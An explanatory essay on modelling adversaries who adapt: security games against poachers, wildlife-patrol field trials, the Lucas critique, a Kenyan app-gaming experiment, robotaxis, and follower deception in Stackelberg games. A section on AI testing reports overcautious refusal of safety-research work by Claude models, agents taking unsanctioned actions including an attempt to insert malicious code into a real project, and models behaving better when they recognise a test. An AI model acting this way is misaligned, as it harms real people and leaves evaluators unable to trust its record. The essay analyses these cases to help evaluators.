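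The compromise can also produce strategies between the two extremes. In another of Ganzfried's examples, a defender chooses which of three targets to protect, and ε between 31% and 57% leads to a strategy that is neither the equilibrium nor the maximin one. From the payoffs given, its worst-case value is about −1.8, compared with −3.1 for the equilibrium strategy and −1.0 for the maximin strategy. (Defenders who face human attackers can also bound their losses by modelling how people choose targets.)

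A safe equilibrium exists for any number of players, although computing one is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. A modeller with an opponent model can use it in place of the harmful play, which extends restricted Nash responses beyond zero-sum games. But ε is a belief about the opponent, so setting it does not cap losses. A driver who sets ε at 5% in Chicken may swerve only 90% of the time, and gets −1.9 if the other driver always goes straight. The modeller also needs to know the opponent's payoffs to work out the self-interested part of the opponent's play, and these payoffs are often what it is trying to infer.

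In repeated games, the modeller can instead try to make exploitation unprofitable. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) presents an algorithm that adapts to several classes of opponent but switches to punishing the opponent if it finds evidence of exploitation. An opponent then has no incentive to hold the modeller below a payoff defined as fair. A driver could use this approach with the commuter who refuses to yield so that the driver will keep giving way. Because the approach works by deterrence, it protects the driver only if the commuter cares enough about future mornings to avoid the punishment.

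## Human attackers in security games

When a security force fails to protect a target, its loss seldom equals the attacker's gain, so it can't rely on the guarantees for zero-sum games. Researchers model its problem as a security game, a type of Stackelberg game in which the defender moves first. The defender has too few patrols to protect every target, so it chooses the probability of covering each one. The attacker watches, learns these probabilities and picks a target. Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshals have both used programs based on this model, according to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014).

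### Two sites and one patrol

Suppose rangers can patrol one of two sites each day, a plain with many antelope or a forest with a few animals of a rare species. If a poacher goes to the patrolled site, the rangers catch the poacher and gain 1, and the poacher loses 1. A poacher on the unpatrolled plain takes an antelope and gains 3, and the rangers lose 1. A poacher in the unpatrolled forest takes a rare animal and gains 1, and the rangers lose 10.

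If the rangers patrol the plain on a share x of days, the poacher expects a payoff of 3 − 4x there and 2x − 1 in the forest. A perfectly rational poacher prefers the plain when x is below 2/3. The rangers want to patrol the plain as often as they can without driving the poacher into the forest, so they set x at 2/3. Both sites are then worth 1/3 to the poacher. By the usual convention, the poacher breaks the tie in the rangers' favour and goes to the plain, so the rangers also expect 1/3.

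A noisy-rational poacher goes to the forest half the time. The rangers lose an average of 6.33 when that happens, and 3 overall. Avoiding the exact tie hardly helps. If the rangers patrol the plain on 66% of days, the plain is better for the poacher by 0.04, but with β = 1 the rangers still lose about 2.9. Choosing the forest by mistake barely lowers the poacher's payoff but greatly harms the rangers.

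If the rangers expect a noisy poacher with β = 1, they should patrol the plain on only 28% of days. They then lose 0.59 on average against this poacher and 0.44 against a rational one.

### Limiting the damage from a mistake

A defender who plans for noisy-rational choice (quantal response) needs an estimate of β, and can still do badly if the attacker doesn't follow the formula. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, avoid estimating β with a method called MATCH. It limits what an attacker's mistake can do to the defender:

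defender's loss from the mistake ≤ m × attacker's loss from the mistake.

Both losses are measured against the attacker's best choice, and the defender chooses the multiple m. MATCH looks for the strategy within this limit that does best against a rational attacker. It gives the same worst-case value as the maximin strategy when m is 0, and the usual defence against a perfectly rational attacker when m is very large.

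When m is 1, the rangers patrol the plain on 32% of days. If a poacher goes to the forest by mistake, the poacher's payoff and the rangers' payoff both fall by 2.1.

| Defence | Days on the plain | Rangers' payoff, rational poacher | Rangers' payoff, noisy poacher (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned for a rational poacher | 67% | 0.33 | −3.00 |
| Planned for a noisy poacher | 28% | −0.44 | −0.59 |
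| MATCH, m = 1 | 32% | −0.37 | −0.60 |
| Maximin | 15% | −0.69 | −0.69 |

In this example, MATCH does almost as well against the noisy poacher as a defender who knows β would. But the defender still needs to know the attacker's payoffs to calculate how much the attacker would lose from each mistake.

### MATCH against quantal response

Pita and colleagues compared the two approaches in 8,823 games with 363 people recruited online. In each game, the player attacked one of eight gates protected by three guards, after seeing the payoffs and the probability of a guard at each gate. Players could earn a bonus of 15 cents a point, based on a sample of their games.

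MATCH with m = 1 gave the defender a significantly higher payoff than planning for quantal response in 42 of 100 newly generated settings, and a significantly lower payoff in 6. The other 52 showed no significant difference. Chance alone would produce a few significant results in 100 tests, but not 42.

A badly chosen β might explain the result, so Pita and colleagues fitted a separate β to each of 15 settings that MATCH had won. In a new test with 41 people, MATCH won 8 of them again and the other 7 showed no significant difference. This choice of settings favours MATCH. However, the fitted values of β ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a defender couldn't safely reuse one setting's value in another. Even with the fitted values, a statistical test rejected the quantal-response model in all 15 settings.

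### Separate weights for coverage, reward and penalty

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the noise but changed what people respond to. In their model, subjective-utility quantal response (SUQR), the probability of an attack on target t is

exp(w₁x + w₂R + w₃P) / Σ exp(w₁x′ + w₂R′ + w₃P′).

Here x is the target's coverage probability, R is the attacker's reward if the target is unguarded, and P is the penalty (a negative number) if it is guarded. The sum runs over all targets. Nguyen and colleagues estimated weights of −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty from the choices of 33 people in ten games.

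Ten percentage points of extra coverage therefore reduce the odds of an attack by 63%, regardless of the reward and penalty. In ordinary quantal response, the same change has a larger effect when the reward and penalty are large. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may use simple rules of thumb instead of calculating expected payoffs.

The two models' predictions can differ widely. If the rangers patrol the plain on two-thirds of days, quantal response predicts that half of the attacks will be in the forest. SUQR with these weights predicts 93%, because the forest has only half the plain's coverage. At that rate, the rangers would lose 5.8 on average.

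In a test on 100 payoff settings, SUQR's predictions were consistent with people's choices in 51% of the settings, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. Adding the defender's payoffs to SUQR's formula lowered its figure to 44%.

Nguyen and colleagues then used SUQR to plan defences, in experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games. Each row below covers 22 payoff settings and counts only statistically significant wins.

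| Attackers and game | SUQR won | No significant difference | MATCH won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| The same, with an improved MATCH | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The improved MATCH measures the attacker's losses with SUQR's weights and uses SUQR to choose m, so both methods in the second row rely on a behavioural model. The experts were 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They were closer to rational than the online workers, with a fitted β of 0.91 compared with 0.77. But a defence planned for perfectly rational attackers did worse than SUQR against them in all 22 settings, and significantly worse in 19.

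SUQR's lead over MATCH was smaller when the attackers or the size of the game changed. In the larger game, the lead recovered after Nguyen and colleagues refitted SUQR's weights to 388 new choices. A defender with recent data on similar attackers therefore has good reason to use SUQR, but MATCH is more attractive without such data.

Planning for some noise in an attacker's choices can help even if the noise model is wrong. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) studies defenders who use decoy computers against hackers. In 144 scenarios with errors in the defender's model, planning for quantal response gave the defender 46% to 175% more than planning for a perfectly rational attacker.

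### How many attacks a model needs

Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Three Strategies to Success*, prove that a defender can learn a more general version of SUQR by observing attacks on just three different strategies. In this version, each target's appeal is a linear function, wx + c, with its own slope w and intercept c.

Attack frequencies show only how appealing targets are relative to each other, so one starting level can be set to zero. That leaves 2n − 1 unknowns for n targets. Each strategy gives n − 1 equations, one for the ratio of attacks on each earlier target to attacks on the last. Two strategies give 2n − 2 equations, one too few, while three give enough.

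The strategies have to differ clearly, because halving every difference in coverage between them multiplies the number of attacks required by the proof by 64. In simulations with 8 to 16 targets, the largest error in any target's attack probability averaged about 2 percentage points after about 2,000 attacks on each strategy.

Haghtalab and colleagues consider this realistic for wildlife protection because rangers in some areas find over a thousand snares a year. But a record from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda contains only 655 attacks for 2012, across an area of 2,423 one-square-kilometre cells. At that rate, collecting 6,000 attacks would take about nine years, and the park has far more than 16 targets. The attacks also aren't independent if one poacher sets many snares.

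In *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2016), Sinha, Kar and Tambe tested their analysis on this record. They show that the number of attacks sufficient to learn SUQR grows roughly in proportion to T log T, where T is the number of targets, so going from 10 targets to 100 raises it about twentyfold. They also tried a flexible model that assumes only that attackers respond smoothly to changes in coverage. This model needs a number of attacks that grows much faster with T, but it predicted the number of attacks in each cell of the Ugandan park better than SUQR did. SUQR did better on a small laboratory dataset.

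Sinha and colleagues also explain why a model with accurate predictions can lead to a poor defence. Suppose the rangers patrol the plain on two-thirds of days all year. A model fitted to their records can predict very well how poachers divide their attacks under that schedule. But the records contain no attacks under the 28% schedule, so the model may be badly wrong about the change that would help most. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend collecting attack data on many different strategies rather than a large amount on a few. Three strategies are enough for Haghtalab and colleagues only because they assume that appeal changes linearly.

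In a real park, researchers don't know the rangers' intended probabilities either. They see only the actual patrols, so they have to treat a group of patrols, such as all those from one winter, as a single strategy.

### Field tests in Uganda and Cambodia

The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) predicts where rangers will find signs of poaching. Recent versions learn from past patrol records and features such as terrain, roads and animal density, instead of starting from the poachers' payoffs.

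Gholami, Ford and colleagues (2017), in *Taking it for a Test Drive*, tested one version in and around Queen Elizabeth National Park. Rangers walked about 452 kilometres in 27 areas over five months. They found over three times as much snaring activity in the areas predicted to be high-risk as in the others, and twelve times as much per kilometre walked.

In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) extended the tests to Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They chose blocks that rangers had seldom patrolled and didn't tell the rangers which ones had a high predicted risk. The last column below is calculated from the distances they report.

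| Trial | Predicted risk | Cells patrolled | Cells with poaching | Cells with poaching per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | High | 18 | 6 (33%) | 8.4 |
| | Medium | 21 | 5 (24%) | 15.7 |
| | Low | 10 | 2 (20%) | 15.9 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | High | 36 | 17 (47%) | 8.6 |
| | Medium | 34 | 7 (21%) | 8.4 |
| | Low | 13 | 1 (8%) | 2.2 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | High | 42 | 14 (33%) | 13.5 |
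| | Medium | 40 | 5 (13%) | 4.5 |
| | Low | 36 | 0 | 0 |

The share of cells where rangers found poaching rose with the predicted risk in every trial. But at Murchison Falls, rangers covered more distance in each high-risk cell, which gave them more chances to find poaching there. In the first trial, the number of cells with poaching per unit of distance patrolled fell as predicted risk rose. This measure is also biased, because a cell counts only once however long rangers search it.

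The evidence from Srepok is stronger because rangers covered similar distances at all three risk levels. In a second trial there, they found poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk cells and again none in low-risk cells. Xu and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant in both parks. However, the 42 high-risk cells in the first Srepok trial came from only five blocks, so one poacher working across neighbouring cells could be counted several times.

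Rangers at Srepok removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with the usual 200 or 300. This is weaker evidence for the predictions because the month had no control group. Some of the snares probably also came from outside the test blocks, since the rangers found poaching in 32 cells that month but in only 19 test-block cells over the whole two-month trial.

### Poaching that rangers don't see

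Suppose poachers use two cells equally often, but rangers find the snares 60% of the time in the cell they patrol heavily and 15% of the time in the other. The record will show four times as much poaching in the first cell, and rangers who follow a model trained on that record will go back there. *Spatio-temporal trends of illegal activities from ranger collected data*, which covers Queen Elizabeth National Park from 1999 to 2012, concludes that researchers need to model patrol effort to reduce bias.

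PAWS treats a record of "no poaching" as less reliable if rangers hardly patrolled the cell. It trains a series of models, each on fewer of these doubtful records than the last, but all on every record of poaching. On average, this made the system about 10 percentage points more likely to rank a cell with detected poaching above one without it. But the test records contain only what rangers found, so they can't be used to measure how well the system predicts undetected poaching.

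The patrol planner also has a form of safety margin. The more uncertain the model's prediction for a cell, the more the planner lowers the predicted chance of finding snares there. Xu and colleagues report that this increases detection by 30% on average, but they compare the plans using the model's own lowered predictions, not snares found in the field. The margin also steers rangers away from places with little data, so predictions for those places stay uncertain. Xu and colleagues suggest that managers could use the same uncertainty estimates to send some patrols there.

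### Poachers who move

Poachers seem to respond to patrols. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) analyses records from Queen Elizabeth National Park and finds that more patrols in a cell make poaching there less likely in the next period. More patrols in neighbouring cells make poaching in that cell more likely, which suggests that some poachers move to nearby cells. The evidence elsewhere is weaker. *Game Theory on the Ground* (2020) cites an earlier study by Dancer in which patrols deterred snaring at only one of four sites.

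This is an interaction-driven shift, because a risk map that redirects patrols also changes where the risk is. The model Xu and colleagues used accounts for past patrols in the same cell but not in neighbouring ones, so it could miss poachers who move to an adjacent cell. Their field trials measured where rangers found poaching, not how poachers reacted to the new patrols.

The developers planned to include risk maps in the next version of SMART, a patrol-recording program used in more than 800 protected areas, according to Mongabay's *Where to patrol next?* (2020). Recommended patrol routes weren't ready, partly because rangers follow clues such as trampled grass instead of a fixed path. During a PAWS visit to a reserve in Belize, rangers checking some of the high-risk areas found hunting bait and illegal logging, according to a later account by SMART. Mongabay's *Tech alone won't stop poaching,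 but it's changing how rangers work* (2025) describes how managers at Kafue National Park in Zambia use SMART to combine records from 49 patrol teams, and EarthRanger to follow vehicles, patrols and collared animals. Such records could give a predictor more data, but to measure how poachers adapt, managers would also have to vary patrols deliberately and track poaching in the surrounding cells.

A poacher who knows about the model could also mislead the defender by imitating another type of poacher, and the defender might then do better to wait before acting on what it learns.

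## Evidence that people and AI models change when they know they are modelled

Poachers can move in response to patrols without knowing that anyone has modelled them. People who know they have been modelled can respond to the rule based on the model, sometimes before it affects them. Economists ran into this problem when they began using statistical models of the economy to choose government policy.

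### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a relation estimated under one policy need not hold under another. The equations in an economic model describe people's decisions, which depend on what people expect. A new policy changes what they have reason to expect, so it can change the relation that economists were using to predict its effects.

One of Lucas's examples is consumer spending. Suppose households spend 90% of what they believe is their lasting income. In the past they couldn't tell lasting rises from temporary ones, so they treated each rise as partly lasting and spent about 30 of any extra 100 in the first year. An economist could estimate that figure accurately from past data. Then the government announces a payment of 100. If households know it is a one-off, and discount the future by about 5% a year, it adds only about 5 to their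 lasting income and they spend 4.5 of it in the first year. If they know the payment will come every year, they spend 90. The estimate of 30 is therefore far too high for the one-off payment and far too low for the yearly one.

Lucas also argued that good short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can evaluate a new policy. Forecasters at the time regularly re-estimated their equations and corrected for recent errors, so their forecasts stayed accurate while the underlying relations drifted. Similarly, a robot's predictor that engineers retrain every week may predict people's responses to the current safety margin very well and still be useless for choosing a different one.

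The argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how far any particular relation will shift. Measuring that requires an experiment in which only some people learn the rule.

### Paying people in Kenya to fool an app

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) report such an experiment with 1,557 adults in Nairobi. The participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as the number of calls they made and texts they received. The app imitated those of digital lenders, who use phone records to decide whom to lend to. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid participants according to the app's prediction of a personal characteristic, such as income or performance on an intelligence test. The researchers had already measured these characteristics in a survey.

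In some early weeks, pay didn't depend on phone use, so the app recorded people's natural behaviour. In other weeks, the researchers paid randomly chosen participants for a single behaviour, for example 12 shillings for every incoming call, to find out how easily people could change it. In the last stage, they offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) for using the phone the way a high-income earner would, for example.

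In this last stage, participants were randomly assigned either an ordinary prediction rule or one designed to withstand manipulation. Separately, a random subset saw the rule. They got the payment formula in plain words and a set of sliders for working out what different behaviour would earn, according to a 2026 appendix by Björkegren and colleagues. The rest knew only which characteristic the app was meant to predict.

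### Pricing in manipulation

The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a standard method that predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of a few behaviours. People with higher incomes had made more calls and sent fewer texts, so the income rule added 0.625 US cents for each call made and took off 0.395 cents for each text sent. (It also paid a little for texts received.)

The robust rule assumes that changing a behaviour becomes harder the further people move from their habits. If a change of size d costs a person ½ × c × d², the most profitable change is

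d = payment per action / c.

Björkegren and colleagues estimated c at 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made. The ordinary rule should therefore lead a typical participant to send 0.395 / 0.035 = 11 fewer texts a week but make only 1.3 more calls. The robust method calculates these changes for each set of weights it considers and picks the weights that would be most accurate after people react. For income, it cut the deduction per text sent from 0.395 cents to 0.107 and reduced the payment per call only slightly. This makes the modeller the leader in a Stackelberg game, who commits to a rule after allowing for the followers' responses.

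Gaming makes the rule less accurate because people differ in how easily they can change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th, so a rule meant to pay people based on their income also pays them for their skill at gaming it. If everyone reacted in the same way, shifting all the payments by a constant would make the rule as accurate as before.

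### How behaviour and accuracy changed

When participants knew only that the app was guessing their income, they made about 5 fewer calls a week than in the control weeks and sent about 12 more texts. Both changes were the opposite of what the rule rewarded. Participants who saw the rule made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. None of these differences is precise enough to be convincing alone. But across all the rules tested, 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when people saw the rule, compared with 39% when they knew only that one existed.

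The table shows the typical error in payments, in dollars, averaged over all the characteristics. (It is the square root of the mean squared error.)

| Condition | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no reward for changing behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Predicted error if people see the rule | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Actual error, rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual error, rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

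Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Switching from the ordinary rule to the robust one and disclosing it raised error by 9.3%. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reported increases of 23% and 8%. When the rules were disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's, a statistically significant difference. For income alone, it was 5% lower, which could easily be chance.

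The robust rule works as a safety margin. It is about 2% less accurate than the ordinary rule if nobody reacts, but considerably more accurate when people know how it works. The predicted size of the reactions is less reliable. The behavioural model correctly predicted that the robust rule would do better, but it also predicted that disclosure would more than double the ordinary rule's error. A safety margin based on that prediction would have been several times too large.

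The setting also limits how far the result generalizes. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence, so the payments were inaccurate even before anyone manipulated them. Participants had a week to respond to each offer, while a borrower who faces the same lender for years has time to find better tricks. But Björkegren and colleagues discussed how to change phone behaviour with participants when they joined, which probably made the participants better at changing it than most borrowers would be at first.

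Few modellers can run months of experiments to measure c. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The guesses correlated only weakly (0.30) with the measured costs. Even so, an income rule built on the guesses had a predicted error of $3.64 once disclosed, compared with $3.88 for the ordinary rule and $3.59 for one built on the measured costs. For a rule predicting intelligence, using the guesses made almost no difference. These results are simulated, but they suggest that a rough idea of which behaviours are easy to fake can help.

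### Pedestrians and cautious cars

If an automated car always brakes for pedestrians, they may learn this by watching, even if nobody tells them. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) treats crossing the road as a game of Chicken between a pedestrian and a car. Today pedestrians usually yield, even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car has no drunk or distracted driver, and its makers program it to obey the law, so a pedestrian can step out in front of it with little risk as long as it has room to brake.

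Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 unit of value from the time saved by stepping out, and loses 10,000 units if hit. Stepping out is worthwhile if the chance of being hit is below about 1 in 10,000. The pedestrian should therefore wait if one human driver in 1,000 would fail to stop, but should step out in front of an automated car that fails only once in 100,000 encounters. The car's reliability makes it exploitable, and records collected while people still feared cars would not show that pedestrians would start stepping out.

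In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Millard-Ball predicts that automated cars would be slow in dense city centres because pedestrians would cross at will and cyclists would ride in front of them. Other automated cars might cut in too, since their owners would know that the car behind will brake. City planners could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or accept the change and give more of the street to pedestrians.

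The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports, based on the paper, that the prediction depends on pedestrians being able to tell which cars are automated. With the numbers above, a pedestrian who can't tell should wait until about 91% of cars are automated. Robotaxis with a company name and roof sensors are easier to recognise, so pedestrians could start exploiting them much earlier.

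### What happens on real streets

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) studied how people respond to a driverless car without using a working automated car. They hid a trained driver inside a car-seat costume, so that the car appeared to be driving itself, and observed 67 people who met it at a crosswalk or a traffic circle. They present the study as a proof of concept for the method. The method suits measuring first reactions, but people would learn to exploit such cars over many encounters, after seeing them stop repeatedly.

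The more recent evidence comes mostly from journalism about Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities. *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (electrive, December 2025) reported that the cars now hesitated less, passed obstacles more closely and overtook more quickly. Waymo confirmed that it had made them more assertive, saying that cars that drive too passively can disrupt traffic. In *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025), a Waymo director gave the example of crossing a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck.

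Pixel Envy's *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers* quotes a passage in which the Journal's reporter compares the cars to a rule-following nice guy tired of being taken advantage of. Waymo's own stated reason fits Millard-Ball's prediction that cautious cars will be at a disadvantage in traffic, but a hesitant car would hold up traffic even if nobody exploited it.

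The Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tried crossing in front of Waymo cars at a crosswalk. They stopped about three times in ten, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks*, but Fowler could make one stop by darting into the street. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that Waymo told Fowler its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will really cross. One person's experience can't establish how often the cars stop, but it illustrates how yielding only to people who seem likely to cross rewards those who step out abruptly, because the car drives past those who wait politely. Millard-Ball expected pedestrians to have this incentive to be unpredictable.

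The best measurements available are of crashes. Waymo (2026) reports that its system reduces injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians by 93%. But crash statistics leave out pedestrians who step out and force a car to brake safely, so this figure doesn't measure how often people exploit the cars' caution. If anything, a good safety record gives people more reason to step out. A direct test would count how often people step out in front of automated and human-driven cars at the same crossings, and repeat the count as people get used to the automated cars. Until that is done, Millard-Ball's prediction remains plausible but untested.

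### AI models that recognise a test

Evaluators also build a response model when they use an AI model's behaviour in test scenarios to predict how it will behave in real use. The prediction can fail if the AI model recognises the test and therefore behaves differently.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, studied whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a setting meant to resemble real work at an AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models frequently refused to engage with the work. When a model refuses, the evaluator doesn't learn what it would have done had it carried on. The lack of confirmed sabotage also doesn't show whether the models believed the setting was real.

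On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of hacking abilities. Some of the AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models and flagged 19 (16%). These agents had open internet access and some safety filters turned off, so evaluators shouldn't treat 16% as the rate for ordinary use.

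In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI examined why Mythos 5 had pursued this attack. The reason matters for setting a safety margin. If the model took its target to be part of the exercise, the attack is weak evidence of how it would treat a target it believed to be real, but if it knew that the project was real, it could behave the same way in ordinary use. The model's actions are the same in both cases, so a record of them alone can't show which explanation is correct.

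A model could also behave better because it recognises a test, which would make it look safer than it is. Suppose an older model attacks in 20% of test runs and never recognises a test, while a newer one attacks in 5%. If the newer model recognises 75% of the tests and never attacks in those, it attacks in 20% of the rest. It would then attack as often as the older model when it believes the situation is real.

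### Margins based on test behaviour

An evaluator can allow for this by excluding the runs that the model recognised as tests and counting how many remain. The driver at the junction needed 302 yields without a refusal to be 95% confident that the refusal rate was below 1 in 101. An evaluator with 302 runs without misbehaviour can make the same claim about an AI model's misbehaviour rate only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use.

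| Share of tests the model recognises | Runs that still count | 95% upper bound on misbehaviour when it sees no test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 302 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 151 | 2.0% |
| 80% | 60 | 4.9% |
| 95% | 15 | 18% |
| All | 0 | No bound |

These figures are deliberately pessimistic because they assume that a model's behaviour in tests it recognises carries no information about its behaviour in the rest. If a model behaves well in both, the evaluator will keep too large a margin. Filling in the first column is harder, because counting the runs in which a model mentions a test misses any in which it recognises one without saying so, and includes some in which the suspicion didn't affect its behaviour.

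The Kenyan experiment avoided the equivalent problem by randomly choosing who saw the rule. Evaluators can likewise run the same task in versions that differ only in how much they look like a test. If the model behaves differently between versions, the evaluator should base the margin on the version with the worse behaviour. Even that margin will be too small if the model recognised both versions as tests.

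## How a modelled party misleads or hides from its modeller

An AI model that recognises a test can behave differently during it, leaving its evaluator with a false record of how it normally behaves. A party that knows how its modeller learns can go further, behaving in ways that teach the modeller whichever model suits the party best. It might do this to influence the modeller's decisions, or only to hide its goals.

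### A poacher who imitates another type

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a defender patrols one of two conservation areas and a poacher attacks one of them. The poacher's payoffs change with black-market prices during the year. The defender knows that the poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B, but not which.

| Area patrolled | Area attacked | Defender | Type-A poacher | Type-B poacher |
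|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

If the defender patrols area 1 on a share x of days, a type-A poacher expects 3 − 4x from attacking area 1 and 4x/3 − 1 from attacking area 2. Both equal 0 when x is 3/4. By the usual convention, the poacher breaks the tie in the defender's favour and attacks area 1, so the defender gets 0.5, the most it can get against type A. Against type B, the best x is 1/2. The poacher again attacks area 1, and both sides get 0.

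The defender can find out the poachers' type by patrolling area 1 on 60% of days for a while, because type A then does better in area 1 and type B in area 2. If poachers respond truthfully, the defender can choose the right patrols for each type and gets 0.25 on average.

But a type-A poacher can attack area 2 during the test, as type B would. The defender then patrols each area half the time. The poacher keeps acting like type B, which now means attacking area 1, and gets

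0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 = 1

instead of 0. Type B has nothing to gain by imitating type A. The defender therefore sees type-B behaviour from everyone, and its expected payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.

### A policy that removes the incentive

Ignoring the poacher's type doesn't help the defender, because the best single patrol schedule for both types also gives the defender 0. Gan and colleagues instead have the defender commit to a policy in advance. The policy sets a patrol schedule for each type the poacher might appear to be, along with the attack that schedule should induce.

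In the best policy for this example, the patrols hardly change. The defender still patrols area 1 on 3/4 of days against apparent type A. Against apparent type B it patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time, which is enough to make type B prefer area 2. A type-A poacher who imitates type B then has to attack area 2 as well, and gets

0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × (−1) = −1/3.

Honest behaviour gives this poacher 0, so it no longer has an incentive to imitate. The defender gets 0.5 from type A and −0.005 from type B, an average of 0.2475. It has recovered 99% of what it lost by giving up a tie-break that seemed to favour it.

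This works only if the type-A poacher keeps imitating type B. If it instead attacked area 1 once the defender had set its patrols, it would get almost 1 again. Gan and colleagues leave that case to future work.

The policy also relies on the poacher responding to tiny differences in payoff, and the leader loses more if the difference has to be larger. Gan and colleagues measured this loss in randomly generated games with five follower types and follower payoffs between −1 and 1. The leader lost 2% to 3% of its payoff when they required the follower to prefer the intended choice by at least 0.01, and 33% to 39% when they required at least 0.1.

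### Why the best policy is hard to compute

If followers are truthful, the leader can work out its best strategy for each type separately. If they can deceive it, the leader has to consider the types together, because a strategy that works well against one type may tempt another type to imitate the first.

Gan and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee the leader much more than 1/n of the best possible payoff when there are n follower types, even if the follower has only three actions. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. They start from the known hard problem of finding the largest group of points in a network with no two directly connected. They then build a game with one follower type for each point. The leader's payoff depends on how many types it can induce to imitate one special type, but it can never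 induce two types whose points are connected. A fast way to find good policies would therefore also be a fast way to solve the network problem.

Finding the leader's best policy is difficult when there are many types. With a small fixed number, the leader can find it in reasonable time. The problem also becomes manageable if the leader may choose at random among several schedules for each type and must make honesty every type's best option. Randomising can also raise the leader's payoff. In an example with three types, the leader gets 2/3 by randomising and at most 1/3 otherwise.

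Typical losses may be much smaller than the worst case. In most of the random games, a leader who naively trusted a deceitful follower earned nearly as much as one facing a truthful follower, though the loss grew with the number of types. But random games are probably a poor guide to poaching. Gan and colleagues expect deception to be more common and more harmful in security games, where the two sides' interests conflict.

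### When deception helps the leader

Deception can help both sides if the follower needs the leader's trust. Gan and colleagues use the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which the leader chooses first. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3.

A truthful follower always defects, because defecting is better for it whatever the leader does. The leader therefore defects too, and both get −2. Suppose instead that the follower behaves as if mutual cooperation were worth 1 to it rather than −1. The leader then has a reason to believe that the follower will return cooperation, so the leader cooperates and both get −1.

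This assumes that the leader picks a single action. A leader who can randomise would cooperate only half the time with this follower, which would leave the follower with a payoff of −2, no better than before. The follower does better with a smaller lie. If it acts as if mutual cooperation were worth 0.1, the leader cooperates 91% of the time, and the payoffs are −0.91 for the leader and −1.18 for the follower.

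### Steering the leader to any outcome above its maximin value

The type-A poacher could imitate only one other type. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) let the follower fake any payoffs. They prove that the follower can then steer the leader to any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin value, and to no others.

In the proof, the follower uses a threat to get the leader to play strategy x. It responds to x with action j, and to every other strategy with whatever action is worst for the leader. The leader learns that it can't earn more than its maximin value by playing anything else, so x looks like its best choice if x earns at least that much. The follower can't push the leader below that value, because the leader could switch to its maximin strategy and do better.

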